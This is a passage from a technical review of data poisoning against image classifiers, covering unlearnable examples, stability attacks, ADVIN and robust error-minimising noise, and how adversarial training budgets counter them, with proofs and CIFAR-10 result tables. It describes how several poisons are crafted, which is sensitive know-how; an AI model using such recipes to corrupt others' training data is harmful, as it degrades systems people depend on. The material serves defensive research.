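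Error-minimising perturbations instead add a pattern that corresponds to the label. The network can lower its training loss by recognising the pattern, without learning what the object looks like. Clean test images lack the pattern, so the network has little basis for classifying them. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, describe such a pattern as a shortcut, which a network learns before more complicated features.

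Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, measured how heavily a network relies on the shortcut. They trained a ResNet-18 on images with error-minimising perturbations, then tested it on the perturbations alone. It predicted the matching class 99.98% of the time. When they added a perturbation made for one class to an image of another, the network predicted the perturbation's class 99.9% of the time.

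### Why the adversarial loss limits the clean loss

Adversarial training works against both kinds of poison because its search can include the original image. Let xᵢ be a clean image with label yᵢ and xᵢ′ its poisoned copy, at most ε away. The difference xᵢ − xᵢ′ is then also a perturbation of size at most ε, and adding it to the poisoned copy gives back the clean image. If the training budget is ε, the worst perturbation in the search is at least as damaging as this one:

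$$L(\theta,x_i,y_i)\ \le\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x_i'+\delta,y_i)$$

Averaging both sides over the training set shows that the ordinary loss on the clean images cannot exceed the adversarial loss on the poisoned ones. A defender who achieves a low adversarial loss therefore also achieves a low loss on clean images they have never seen.

Tao and colleagues proved this result for whole distributions in *Better Safe Than Sorry*. They use the ∞-Wasserstein distance, under which one distribution is within ε of another if you can turn one into the other by moving each example at most ε and keeping its label. This distance is symmetric, so if the poisoned distribution is within ε of the clean one, the clean one is also within ε of the poisoned one. Adversarial training minimises the worst loss over all distributions within ε of the poisoned data, and the clean distribution is one of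 these.

The proof holds for any classifier, any norm and any way of choosing the perturbations, as long as the labels are correct and both budgets use the same norm. However, it bounds only the clean loss, and some poisons aim to lower robust accuracy instead. The proof also requires a limit on the size of the poison. *Detecting and Corrupting Convolution-based Unlearnable Examples* (2025) describes poisons that blur images with a different filter for each class. These poisons have no such limit, and they defeated earlier defences.

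Practical training also does not fully meet the theorem's conditions. PGD may miss the worst perturbation, so the defender's measured loss can be lower than the true adversarial loss. With a finite training set, the inequality applies only to the clean versions of the training images, so the model still has to generalise to new ones.

Tao and colleagues conclude that if the training budget is smaller than the poison budget, a low adversarial loss no longer guarantees a low clean loss. They also conclude that a larger training budget preserves the guarantee but can make it very loose, because the search then includes perturbations larger than any the poisoner could have made.

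The budget also has to cover the right part of the input. Tao and colleagues showed this with images that had a handwritten digit in one half and a CIFAR-10 photograph of a car or truck in the other. The digit always matches the class, so a network trained in the ordinary way learns to use the digit and ignore the photograph. Earlier researchers had found that adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on the whole image did not help. Tao and colleagues instead let the perturbation change the digit in any way but leave the photograph untouched. With the digits randomised, a VGG-16 network trained this way classified 91% of images correctly, compared with about 49% after ordinary training.

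### A worked example with a poison budget of 0.2

The earlier Gaussian example, with one strong feature of mean 1 and 300 weak features of mean 0.1, shows how the two budgets interact. An error-maximising poison with a budget of 0.2 shifts every feature towards the wrong label. The strong feature's mean falls to 0.8, and each weak feature's mean falls from 0.1 to −0.1. (Tao and colleagues shift only the weak features, which gives slightly different figures.)

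Ordinary training on these data gives the strong feature a weight of 0.8 and each weak feature a weight of −0.1. On clean inputs, the score has a mean of 0.8 − 300 × 0.1 × 0.1 = −2.2 and a standard deviation of 1.91. Clean accuracy is therefore Φ(−1.15), or 12.4%.

Adversarial training again moves every weight towards zero by the training budget. In the table, "attacked poisoned data" means accuracy on the poisoned distribution under an attack as large as the training budget. The defender can measure this accuracy. The last column shows the result of training with the same budget on unpoisoned data.

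| Training budget | Attacked poisoned data | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy without the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.2% | 12.4% | 97.7% |
| 0.05 | 87.4% | 25.6% | 97.2% |
| 0.1 | 75.8% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.2 | 72.6% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 61.8% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.8 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 84.1% |

At budgets of 0 and 0.05, the defender measures high accuracy on the poisoned data, but the model fails on clean inputs. The theorem applies at budgets of 0.2 and above, where clean accuracy is at least the figure in the second column. At 0.5, the theorem guarantees only 61.8%, although the actual clean accuracy is still 84.1%.

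Clean accuracy has already recovered at a training budget of 0.1, half the poison budget. The poisoner uses the first 0.1 of the poison budget to cancel each weak feature's original mean, so only the remaining 0.1 makes the feature point the wrong way. In general, an error-maximising poison of size ε leaves a weak feature of mean η with a misleading mean of ε − η, which a training budget of ε − η removes. The necessary training budget gets closer to the poison budget as the original features get weaker.

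A training budget of 0.8 is too large because the poison has reduced the strong feature's mean to 0.8 and no usable feature remains. Without the poison, training would work at any budget below 1. The poison therefore narrows the range of useful budgets from both ends.

An error-minimising poison of 0.2 instead raises the strong feature's mean to 1.2 and each weak feature's mean to 0.3. Ordinary training then relies too much on the weak features, but clean accuracy falls only from 97.7% to 97.2%. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.2 subtracts exactly what the poison added, which restores the original weights and 97.7% accuracy. The same training on clean data would give only 84.1%, so this poison offsets the accuracy loss that adversarial training usually causes.

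Error-minimising poisons can harm neural networks far more than the example suggests. An optimal linear classifier uses every feature in proportion to its strength, whereas a network may learn the easiest pattern and neglect the others. Tao and colleagues cite earlier research on this preference, known as simplicity bias, to explain why even random patterns can be effective poisons.

### Budget sweeps on CIFAR-10

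Tao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with different adversarial budgets on CIFAR-10 images poisoned with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The best training budget was about 0.25 when each image had its own perturbation, whether error-maximising or error-minimising, and about 0.4 when all images in a class shared one optimised perturbation. Random noise shared within each class was the easiest to counter, and a training budget of about 0.1 removed much of its effect. Exceeding the best budget lowered accuracy slightly, while too small a budget left much of the poison's effect.

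All of these training budgets are below the poison budget, as in the Gaussian example. A shared perturbation may require a larger training budget because it shifts the whole class in one direction, whereas separate perturbations partly cancel. Zhu and colleagues found that error-minimising perturbations made separately for images of the same class had an average cosine similarity of 0.12, where 1 means the same direction. This reasoning does not explain why shared random noise is so easy to remove.

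Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested larger poisons, with an ℓ2 budget of 1. One was their own autoregressive poison, which needs neither a crafting model nor access to the rest of the dataset. To generate it, they fill the first two rows and columns of a grid with random numbers and slide a three-by-three window across it. Each new value is a weighted sum of the other eight values in the window. The weights are specific to the class and colour channel. They then scale the finished pattern to the budget.

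The patterns look complicated, but a small filter containing the same weights can recognise them, because it outputs zero on its matching pattern. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used this property to build a three-layer convolutional network by hand that classified the patterns perfectly. Such a simple signal makes a good shortcut, and a ResNet-18 trained normally on the poisoned images had only 11.8% accuracy on clean images.

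They then trained adversarially with several ℓ2 budgets. Each figure in the table is accuracy on clean test images.

| Training budget | Clean training data | Error-maximising poison | Error-minimising poison | Autoregressive poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 87.1% | 33.3% | 70.7% | 33.2% |
| 0.25 | 84.8% | 72.3% | 84.8% | 57.1% |
| 0.5 | 81.2% | 81.2% | 83.0% | 81.3% |
| 0.75 | 77.0% | 78.7% | 79.1% | 79.1% |

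At a training budget of 0.5, half the poison budget, none of the three poisons does measurable harm. Training on poisoned data appears to give slightly higher accuracy than training on clean data in some cases, but repeated runs varied by 2 to 4 points at these budgets. A training budget of 0.25 is enough to counter the error-minimising poison. A defender who does not know which of the three poisons is present should choose 0.5, because accuracy could fall to 57.1% at 0.25, and 0.75 lowers accuracy in every case.

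Zhu and colleagues tested a wider range of training budgets against two ℓ∞ poisons of size 8/255. One adds the same grid of 16 coloured squares to every image in a class, and the other adds error-minimising noise.

| Training budget | Coloured squares | Error-minimising |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.9% | 10.1% |
| 2/255 | 29.6% | 10.1% |
| 3/255 | 50.1% | 18.6% |
| 4/255 | 72.1% | 69.9% |
| 6/255 | 77.0% | 76.5% |
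| 8/255 | 72.7% | 72.1% |
| 12/255 | 67.7% | 67.2% |
| 16/255 | 62.8% | 61.7% |

Accuracy against the error-minimising poison jumps by more than 50 points when the training budget rises from 3/255 to 4/255, much like the threshold in the Gaussian example. It peaks at 6/255 and then falls steadily, so a defender who doubles the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 as a precaution loses about 10 points. This decline is probably the usual drop in accuracy from training with a larger budget. Zhu and colleagues trained without random cropping or flipping, which helps explain why accuracy is low throughout.

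### How large a poison can defeat a given budget

Zhu and colleagues also studied the problem from the poisoner's side. A dataset is linearly separable if a linear classifier can label every example correctly. Clean CIFAR-10 is far from linearly separable, and their best linear classifier fitted only 46.5% of the training images. But if the patterns a poison adds are enough to make the images separable, a network can fit them without learning anything about the objects.

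Their most useful theorem shows how to preserve this shortcut under adversarial training. Suppose that a class-specific pattern of size g, which raises or lowers every colour value by g, makes the data linearly separable. The poisoner then strengthens the pattern by the training budget, for a total poison budget of

$$\epsilon_{\text{poison}}=\epsilon_{\text{training}}+g$$

When the linear classifier compares two classes, only the colour values where their patterns differ affect the result. At each of these, the strengthening adds as much to the correct class's lead as the worst training perturbation can remove. The classifier therefore remains correct on every image adversarial training could generate.

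On CIFAR-10, random patterns of 8/255 very nearly meet the condition. A linear classifier built directly from the patterns labelled 49,963 of the 50,000 poisoned images correctly. The proof applies to each image separately, so for the correctly labelled images, a poison of 16/255 would preserve the shortcut against a training budget of 8/255.

Another theorem states that a poison four times the training budget can be enough. It requires

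$$e^{-d\epsilon^2/8}+e^{-d/50}\le\frac{1}{2NC}$$

where ε is the training budget, d is the number of colour values, N is the number of images and C is the number of classes. With CIFAR-10's values, this holds only for training budgets above about 48/255. For ImageNet pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, the minimum is about 9/255. Zhu and colleagues cite the failure of training at 2/255 against poisons of 8/255 as support for the rule, but the theorem does not cover budgets that small on CIFAR-10.

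They also prove a lower limit on the size of the poison. If the average loss of a linear classifier is at least μ₁ on the clean data and at most μ₂ on the poisoned data, including a penalty on large weights, with μ₁ > μ₂, then the largest poison perturbation must be at least μ₁/(2μ₂(C − 1)). Very small poisons therefore cannot create a linear shortcut of this kind. In their experiments, error-minimising poisons raised the share of images that a linear classifier could fit from 46.5% to 76.6% at a perturbation size of 1/255, 93.2% at 2/255 and 99.9% at 4/255.

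Zhu and colleagues use these figures to explain why training at 6/255 works against poisons of 8/255. The difference of 2/255 is too small to make the data fully separable. By the same reasoning, training at 4/255 should be vulnerable because the difference is 4/255, but clean accuracy at that budget was already about 70%. The theorems show that some poison of a given size can preserve a shortcut, but an existing poison of that size may not, and a network may still learn from the images when a shortcut is available.

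Tao and colleagues' guarantee applies when the training budget equals the poison budget. On CIFAR-10, a poisoner whose budget exceeds the training budget by about 8/255 can preserve a nearly perfect linear shortcut. Between these two points, the outcome depends on the poison. The poisons in the sweeps mostly failed once the training budget reached half to three-quarters of the poison budget, but poisons designed to survive adversarial training can do better.

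### The cost of the defence and the remaining harm

The accuracy gap between ordinary training on clean data and adversarial training on poisoned data has two parts. The first is the accuracy lost by using adversarial training even when the data is clean, which is due to the defence. The second is the further accuracy lost when adversarial training uses poisoned data instead of clean data, which is the harm the poison still does.

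We can separate them using Tao and colleagues' results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where both budgets are 8/255. Ordinary training on clean data gave 94.62% accuracy and adversarial training on the same data gave 85.18%, so the defence lowered accuracy by 9.44 points. The table shows the results for six poisons. The first, L2C, is an earlier attack that trains a separate network to generate the perturbations.

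| Poison | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Remaining harm (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2C | 15.76% | 82.84% | 2.34 |
| Error-maximising, separate for each image | 15.70% | 84.18% | 1.00 |
| Error-minimising, separate for each image | 61.35% | 86.74% | −1.56 |
| Error-maximising, shared by each class | 9.40% | 86.37% | −1.19 |
| Error-minimising, shared by each class | 13.58% | 83.18% | 2.00 |
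| Random noise, shared by each class | 10.12% | 84.57% | 0.61 |

Even for L2C, the most harmful poison under adversarial training, the defence accounts for 80% of the total loss. A negative figure means the model did better with poisoned data than with clean data. The Gaussian example suggests why this could happen with error-minimising poisons, but Tao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

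Training on random noise within the same budget did not work, leaving accuracy at 17.1% for L2C and 10.5% for the shared error-maximising poison. The search for damaging perturbations evidently protects the model. Friendly adversarial training, which stops that search early, reduced the accuracy lost to the defence to 7.19 points. The remaining harm from poisoning was at most 3.21 points, and accuracy was higher than with standard PGD training against five of the six poisons.

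In the autoregressive experiments, the training budget affected both clean accuracy and protection from the poison. Ordinary training on clean data gave 93.6% accuracy. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.125 lowered clean accuracy by 6.5 points, and the autoregressive poison still lowered accuracy by a further 53.9 points. At a budget of 0.5, the reduction in clean accuracy was 12.4 points and the poison had almost no remaining effect. Raising the budget to 0.75 increased the reduction to 16.6 points with no further benefit.

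A defender who uses adversarial training because they suspect poisoning loses accuracy if the data turn out to be clean. If either all the training images are poisoned or none are, Tao and colleagues' figures imply that adversarial training at 8/255 has higher expected clean accuracy than standard training once the probability of poisoning exceeds about 11% to 27%, depending on the poison. A credible threat of poisoning can therefore lower a cautious defender's clean accuracy by more than 9 points even if no images are poisoned.

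The case for adversarial training is much weaker when only some of the images are poisoned. Fowl and colleagues found that ordinary training still reached 88.2% clean accuracy when 80% of the images had error-maximising perturbations, and 85.3% when 90% did. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested six poisons and measured between 85.6% and 87.2% with 70% of the images poisoned, and between 83.0% and 85.0% with 80% poisoned. Adversarial training at 8/255 reached only about 85% on clean data. If clean accuracy is the only goal, adversarial training is therefore likely to be worthwhile only when the poison covers most of the dataset, roughly 70% to 90% or more.

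A defender who already needs robustness against test-time attacks of 8/255 will be using adversarial training anyway. The same training also protects against these poisons, with almost no further loss of accuracy.

Adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy much more on harder datasets. Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 whose clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.13% to 47.91% with adversarial training, but they do not give the training budget. The training data were clean, so the defence accounts for the whole 28-point drop, and they expected a further loss on poisoned data. Newer models lose much less, an average of 8.5 points at 4/255 in Bunzel's comparison. Some of them may owe this to extra training data, which a defender who distrusts the available images may not have.

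## Poisons that lower robustness and the larger budget they demand

Adversarial training can restore clean accuracy on poisoned data and still leave a model easy to attack, because its guarantee against availability poisons limits only the loss on unmodified images. In their 2022 work on stability attacks, Tao and colleagues exploited this gap to lower robust accuracy, using error-minimising perturbations no larger than the training budget. To counter such a poison, a defender has to train with a larger budget than that of the test-time attacks they want to resist.

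### How the poison preserves weak features

In the Gaussian example, adversarial training at 0.2 exactly cancels an error-minimising poison of 0.2. It shrinks the poisoned means of 1.2 and 0.3 to weights of 1.0 and 0.1, the same weights as the standard classifier. Clean accuracy is therefore 97.7%, but accuracy under an attack of 0.2 is 13.6%. Without the poison, the same training would have removed the weak features and reached 84.1% clean accuracy and 78.8% under attack.

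When the training budget exceeds 0.2, only the excess has any effect. Training at 0.25 on the poisoned data gives the same classifier as training at 0.05 on clean data. In the table, "attacked poisoned data" again means accuracy on the poisoned distribution under an attack as large as the training budget. The last two columns give accuracy on clean test inputs before and after an attack of 0.2.

| Training budget | Attacked poisoned data | Clean accuracy | Attack of 0.2 |
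|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 13.6% |
| 0.25 | 90.1% | 97.2% | 28.2% |
| 0.3 | 81.6% | 84.1% | 78.8% |
| 0.4 | 78.8% | 84.1% | 78.8% |

Tao and colleagues prove the general result for linear classifiers on data of this kind. If the weak features have mean η and the error-minimising poison has size ε, adversarial training with a budget of ε produces the standard classifier. A budget of ε + η, here 0.3, restores the robust classifier, and any smaller budget leaves some weight on every weak feature. At a budget of 0.29, each of those weights is only 0.01, and accuracy under an attack of size 0.2 is already 67.8%.

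They also prove that, in this setting, an error-maximising poison of size ε does no harm if the training budget is also ε and η/2 ≤ ε < 1/2. The lower bound keeps the shifted weak means within ε of zero, so adversarial training removes those features, and the upper bound ensures that the strong feature survives.

### A budget that covers every poison

For other data and other poisons, Tao and colleagues prove that a training budget of 2ε is enough when the poisoner and the test-time attacker each have a budget of ε. The proof uses the triangle inequality and also works when the two budgets differ.

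Suppose the poisoner changes a training image x to x′ = x + p, where p is no larger than ε_poison. A test-time attack on the original image would produce x + δ, where δ is no larger than ε_test. Measured from the poisoned image, this is a perturbation of δ − p, whose size is at most ε_test + ε_poison. Adversarial training with that budget therefore includes the attacked image in its search:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon_{\text{test}}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\ \le\ \max_{\|\delta'\|\le\epsilon_{\text{test}}+\epsilon_{\text{poison}}}L(\theta,x'+\delta',y)$$

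If the poisoner raises a colour value from 100 to 108 and an attacker could lower the original value to 92, adversarial training has to search as far as 16 levels below the value the defender sees. For a test-time budget of 4/255 and a poison budget of 8/255, a training budget of 12/255 is sufficient. Setting the test-time budget to zero gives the earlier bound on the clean loss.

"Sufficient" here means that a low adversarial loss on the poisoned images implies a low loss on their clean versions, even under attack. The model still has to generalise to new images, and training may never reach a low loss at such a large budget. Two budgets of 8/255 add up to 16/255, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at that budget is typically only about 65% to 75%.

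Following the rule can even be harmful. In the Gaussian example, suppose the poisoner and the test-time attacker each have a budget of 0.4 and the poison is error-maximising. The strong feature's mean falls to 0.6, so a training budget of 0.8 removes it along with the weak ones, and the classifier can only guess. A training budget of 0.4 would have kept the strong feature and given 72.6% accuracy under an attack of 0.4. The inequality still holds at 0.8, but the accuracy it guarantees is no better than guessing.

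### The attack on CIFAR-10

To poison CIFAR-10, Tao and colleagues first trained a crafting model, a ResNet-18, for ten epochs with an adversarial budget of only 2/255. They then ran 100 steps of PGD on each training image to lower this model's loss, with a poison budget of 8/255. Finally, they adversarially trained new ResNet-18 networks on the poisoned images and attacked them at 8/255. MART, in the last row, is a variant of adversarial training that emphasizes misclassified examples. The figures are averages of three runs.

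| Training data | Method | Training budget | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | PGD | 8/255 | 82.17% | 46.99% |
| Poisoned | PGD | 8/255 | 88.07% | 35.44% |
| Poisoned | PGD | 14/255 | 80.00% | 48.63% |
| Poisoned | TRADES | 12/255 | 79.63% | 47.83% |
| Poisoned | MART | 14/255 | 77.29% | 47.67% |

At the conventional budget, the poison raises clean accuracy by 5.9 points and lowers robust accuracy by 11.6, in line with the Gaussian example. Earlier availability poisons of the same size lowered robustness much less. AutoAttack accuracy was 47.3% with Huang and colleagues' error-minimising noise and 46.1% with Fowl and colleagues' error-maximising perturbations.

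The slightly robust crafting model explains part of the difference. A crafting budget of 2/255 lowered the victim's robust accuracy more than any other value the researchers tried, including zero. This may be because, as in the Gaussian example, a weak feature keeps its original strength after the poison and the training budget cancel, so strengthening an extremely fragile feature gains the poisoner little. A slightly robust crafting model probably directs the poison towards features strong enough to influence the victim but too weak to resist an attack of 8/255.

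Tao and colleagues also tested whether the victim had learned more non-robust features. They took training images, chose a random new class for each, and perturbed the image slightly so that the victim would favour that class. They then relabelled the images with the new classes and trained another network on them. The new labels look wrong to a person, so the network can learn to classify ordinary images only from the small features that the victim associates with each class. Its accuracy on the original test images was 56.8% when the victim had trained on poisoned data and 27.5% when the victim had trained on clean data.

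The attack had similar effects on other datasets. At a training budget of 8/255, it lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 50.5% to 35.4% on SVHN, from 24.3% to 18.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 18.5% to 12.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, and raised clean accuracy on all three. Error-maximising perturbations made with the same kind of crafting model did less harm, lowering AutoAttack accuracy on SVHN to 42.5%. The theorem about error-maximising poisons therefore predicts which kind is worse on real images, but not that error-maximising poisons have no effect.

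The poison also works when the attacker does not know which network the defender will use. Perturbations made with a ResNet-18 lowered accuracy against 20-step PGD by 12 to 14 percentage points on five other architectures, from the small MobileNetV2 to the much larger WideResNet-28-10.

### The larger budget as a defence

Training at 14/255, 1.75 times the poison budget, restored robust accuracy to the level of training on clean data at 8/255. The best budget was also 14/255 for MART, and it was 12/255 for TRADES. All three budgets are below the 16/255 that the general theorem requires.

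Other defences helped less. When Tao and colleagues kept the training budget at 8/255 and smoothed the training images with a Gaussian filter, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 35.4% to 40.1%. Covering random patches of the images gave 37.6%, adding random noise gave 36.3%, and a standard set of automatic image alterations gave no improvement.

Training on the poisoned data at 14/255 gave a clean accuracy of 80%, which is 8 points lower than training on the same data at 8/255 but only 2 points lower than training on clean data at 8/255. This is unusually high for such a large training budget, probably because the poison offsets part of the budget, as it does in the Gaussian example. A defender who trains at 14/255 on data that turns out to be clean would not get this benefit and would probably lose considerably more than 2 points.

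Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their defence lowers clean accuracy and that finding the right budget is slow, since each candidate requires a full run of adversarial training. They add that large budgets can make training harder because robust learning needs more data. They suggest combining the larger budget with methods that improve the trade-off on clean data, such as friendly adversarial training and SCORE, but leave this to future work.

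### Why ordinary validation misses the attack

A defender who checks only clean accuracy would prefer the poisoned model, which scores 88% instead of 82%. The defender can detect the attack only by measuring robust accuracy on unpoisoned images.

A defender who compared budgets on images held out from the poisoned dataset would choose the wrong one. In the Gaussian example, under an attack of 0.2, the classifier trained at 0.2 has 97.7% accuracy on poisoned inputs, while the classifier trained at 0.3 has 84.1%. The defender would therefore choose the smaller budget, although its true robust accuracy is 13.6%, compared with 78.8% for the larger one. Tao and colleagues compared budgets by robust accuracy on clean test images, which a defender with only poisoned data could not do.

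The defender needs only a small set of clean images to compare training budgets, though finding images that nobody has altered is harder than collecting enough of them. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 differed by 13 points between training at 8/255 and at 14/255, and with 500 test images the standard error of each figure would be only about 2 points.

An attacker who can also alter the validation images can hide almost any weakness in a model. In *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "hypocritical" for perturbations that make a model correctly classify an image it would otherwise get wrong. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with random labels was no better than guessing on clean images but scored 100% when those images were perturbed by 8/255. This attacker needs access to the finished model or a good substitute for it, whereas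 a stability attack only requires poisoning the data before training.

### When only some images are poisoned

The damage shrinks quickly as the share of clean images grows. Tao and colleagues trained on mixes of clean and poisoned images with a budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracy against 20-step PGD, and the last column is for training on the clean images alone.

| Share of clean images | Clean and poisoned together | Clean images alone |
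|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.6% | – |
| 10% | 41.5% | 30.7% |
| 20% | 43.7% | 38.0% |
| 40% | 47.0% | 45.0% |
| 60% | 49.2% | 47.2% |
| 80% | 50.6% | 49.8% |
| 100% | 50.6% | 50.6% |

An attacker who controls a fifth of the images does no measurable harm, and one who controls two-fifths lowers robust accuracy by little more than a percentage point. Even a defender who could identify all the poisoned images would get a more robust model by keeping them than by deleting them.

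A stability attack is therefore mainly a threat when a single untrusted party supplies nearly the whole dataset. Tao and colleagues mostly assume the attacker has this much control and leave cases with less control to future work.

### ADVIN and poisons of 32/255

*Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) reported a much larger loss of robustness. Its poison, ADVIN (adversarially inducing noise), lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 51.7% to 0.57% against 20-step PGD, and from 85.1% to 56.5% on clean images. The poison budget was 32/255 and the training budget was 8/255, so the poisoner could change each colour value four times as much as the defender allowed for.

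ADVIN assigns each class a fixed wrong class, by default the next one in the list. It then alternates between two steps, starting with an untrained crafting model:

1. PGD perturbs every image towards its assigned wrong class.
2. Adversarial training teaches the crafting model to recognise the perturbed images as members of that wrong class.

The process stops when the crafting model assigns 99% of the perturbed images to the intended wrong classes. The poisoner then releases the images with their original labels. As with Fowl and colleagues' error-maximising poisons, the victim learns to associate one class's features with another class's label. Because the crafting model trains adversarially, the added features are robust enough that the victim still learns them during its own adversarial training.

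Wang and colleagues tested the parts of this design separately. Even at 32/255, perturbations from an ordinarily trained crafting model were almost useless against adversarial training. Perturbations from an adversarially trained crafting model reduced robust accuracy to about 30%, but only if they moved all images of a class towards the same wrong class. Moving each image towards a random class, its least likely class or its most confusing class did not work. Training the crafting model on the poisoned images from the start reduced robust accuracy further, from 31.4% to 0.6%.

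The ADVIN paper describes its method as "irremovable", but its own test of different training budgets contradicts this. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy against PGD at 8/255.

| Training budget | Clean training data | ADVIN |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.6% / 29.3% | 18.1% / 0.0% |
| 4/255 | 90.2% / 41.1% | 22.2% / 0.0% |
| 8/255 | 85.1% / 51.7% | 56.5% / 0.6% |
| 16/255 | 67.9% / 52.5% | 67.4% / 44.3% |
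| 32/255 | 34.5% / 29.4% | 32.5% / 27.8% |

At a training budget of 16/255, half the poison budget, robust accuracy recovers to 44.3%. Clean accuracy is 17.8 points lower than with training on clean data at 8/255, and 17.2 of those points come from the larger budget. The general theorem would require a budget of 40/255 (8/255 for the test-time attack plus 32/255 for the poison), at which the network would probably be useless. An intermediate budget is the better choice here, although no theorem guarantees it.

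The clean-data column shows that, without poisoning, raising the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowers clean accuracy by 17.2 points and raises robust accuracy by less than 1. If either all the data contain ADVIN or none do, the larger budget has the higher expected clean accuracy only when the probability of poisoning exceeds about 61%. A defender who cares mainly about robust accuracy would choose the larger budget at a much lower probability, because it prevents a loss of almost 44 points when the data are poisoned.

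ADVIN is easier to notice than the attack by Tao and colleagues because clean accuracy falls sharply. Its perturbations are also large. Wang and colleagues use examples to argue that changes of 32/255 don't change the true labels, but Addepalli and colleagues found that attacks of this size on CIFAR-10 often change what people see. ADVIN adds robust features of another class, so some of the poisoned images may be close to mislabelled.

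As with the smaller poison, even a small share of clean images helps. When 20% of the training images were clean, robust accuracy rose from 0.6% to 37.9% and clean accuracy from 56.5% to 80.6%. When 80% were clean, robust accuracy was 51.6%, almost the same as with entirely clean data.

The effect varied across other datasets. Robust accuracy fell from 56.9% to 0.5% on SVHN, but only from 27.2% to 11.5% on CIFAR-100. Another test used photographs of ten people's faces to see whether ADVIN could keep others from using personal pictures. Robust accuracy fell from 43.8% to 22.7%, and clean accuracy from 81.3% to 40.8%.

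### Later tests and other attacks on robustness

Wang, Liu and Gao (2024) independently confirmed the effect of error-minimising perturbations in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*. They repeated the attack of Tao and colleagues on CIFAR-100 with a training budget of 4/255 and several poison budgets. Larger poison budgets lowered robust accuracy. On the poisoned data, however, the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images narrowed, so a defender who held out some of the poisoned images would think the model generalised well.

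Huang and colleagues' error-minimising noise also lowered robust accuracy in the same group's CIFAR-10 tests with a training budget of 4/255 and a poison budget of 8/255. It did not do so in the experiments with a training budget of 8/255. A training budget smaller than the poison budget evidently leaves the model vulnerable to more kinds of poison.

Robust error-minimising noise, which Fu and colleagues designed to lower clean accuracy under adversarial training, also works as a stability attack. With both budgets at 8/255, Tao and colleagues found that it reduced AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 33.1%. A version of Tao and colleagues' attack that allows for random cropping and flipping reduced it to 32.8% and took 36 minutes to prepare, while Fu and colleagues' noise took more than 22 hours.

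The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) treats attacks on robustness as a separate category and lists one, ARPS, that preserves normal accuracy. *Deferred Poisoning* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2024) lowers robustness with perturbations that keep the loss at each training image low but make it curve steeply nearby, so that a small change to the image can raise the loss sharply. With a poison budget of only 3/255 on CIFAR-10, an ordinarily trained VGG-16's accuracy fell from 71% to 21% under a weak PGD attack and from 80% to 45% on images with Gaussian noise. Clean accuracy fell from 89% to 75%, which a careful defender would notice, but it hardly changed on Tiny-ImageNet.

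In tests by He and colleagues, PGD adversarial training gave little protection. They measured robustness as the average size of the smallest successful perturbation relative to the image. Against FGSM, this was 1.86% for a VGG-16 trained normally on clean data and 0.58% for one trained normally on poisoned data. Adversarial training on the poisoned data raised robustness only to 0.71%, while a training method that directly penalises the curvature around each image raised it to 1.72%.

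## Poisons built to survive adversarial training, and cheaper defences

Stability attacks lower robustness but leave clean accuracy high. Other poisons aim to keep clean accuracy low even when the victim trains adversarially. They are consistent with the guarantee that a low adversarial loss on the poisoned images implies a low loss on their clean versions. Some use a poison budget well above the training budget, so the guarantee does not apply. Others make the adversarial loss high, so the guarantee gives only a weak bound on the clean loss.

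### Robust error-minimising noise

Adversarial training counters ordinary error-minimising noise. Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, observed this in the training loss on CIFAR-10. The noise made the ordinary loss very low, but as the training budget grew, the adversarial loss on poisoned images approached the adversarial loss on clean ones. They therefore designed noise that keeps the loss low even after the victim has perturbed the image:

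$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|p_i\|\le\epsilon_{\text{poison}}}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon_{\text{design}}} L(\theta,\,x_i+p_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

The innermost step simulates the attack the victim would run during adversarial training, with a budget ε_design that the poisoner has to guess. The middle step chooses the poison pᵢ that keeps the loss low despite this attack. The outer step trains the crafting model on the resulting images.

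The poison budget has to exceed the design budget. Otherwise the simulated attack could set δᵢ = −pᵢ and restore the clean image, so no poison could bring the worst-case loss below the loss on that image. If the poison raises a colour value by 8 levels and the victim can lower it by only 4, at least 4 levels of the change remain. Zhu and colleagues' formula for preserving a shortcut under adversarial training follows the same logic.

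Random cropping and flipping can also weaken the noise, so Fu and colleagues average the loss over several randomly altered copies of each image when choosing the poison. This step reduced the clean accuracy of a victim training at 4/255 from 89.4%, almost the same as with clean data, to 48.2%. On CIFAR-10, each batch needs ten updates of the noise, each update uses five altered copies, and each copy needs its own ten-step attack. That comes to about 550 gradient computations per batch, which is why the noise took 22.6 hours to prepare, compared with 0.4 hours for ordinary error-minimising noise.

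The table gives clean accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Fu and colleagues prepared the robust noise for several design budgets, and the last two columns show those equal to a quarter and a half of the poison budget.

| Poison budget | Training budget | Clean data | Ordinary noise | Robust noise, quarter | Robust noise, half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0 | 94.7% | 13.2% | 20.6% | 27.1% |
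| 8/255 | 2/255 | 92.4% | 71.4% | 25.4% | 30.7% |
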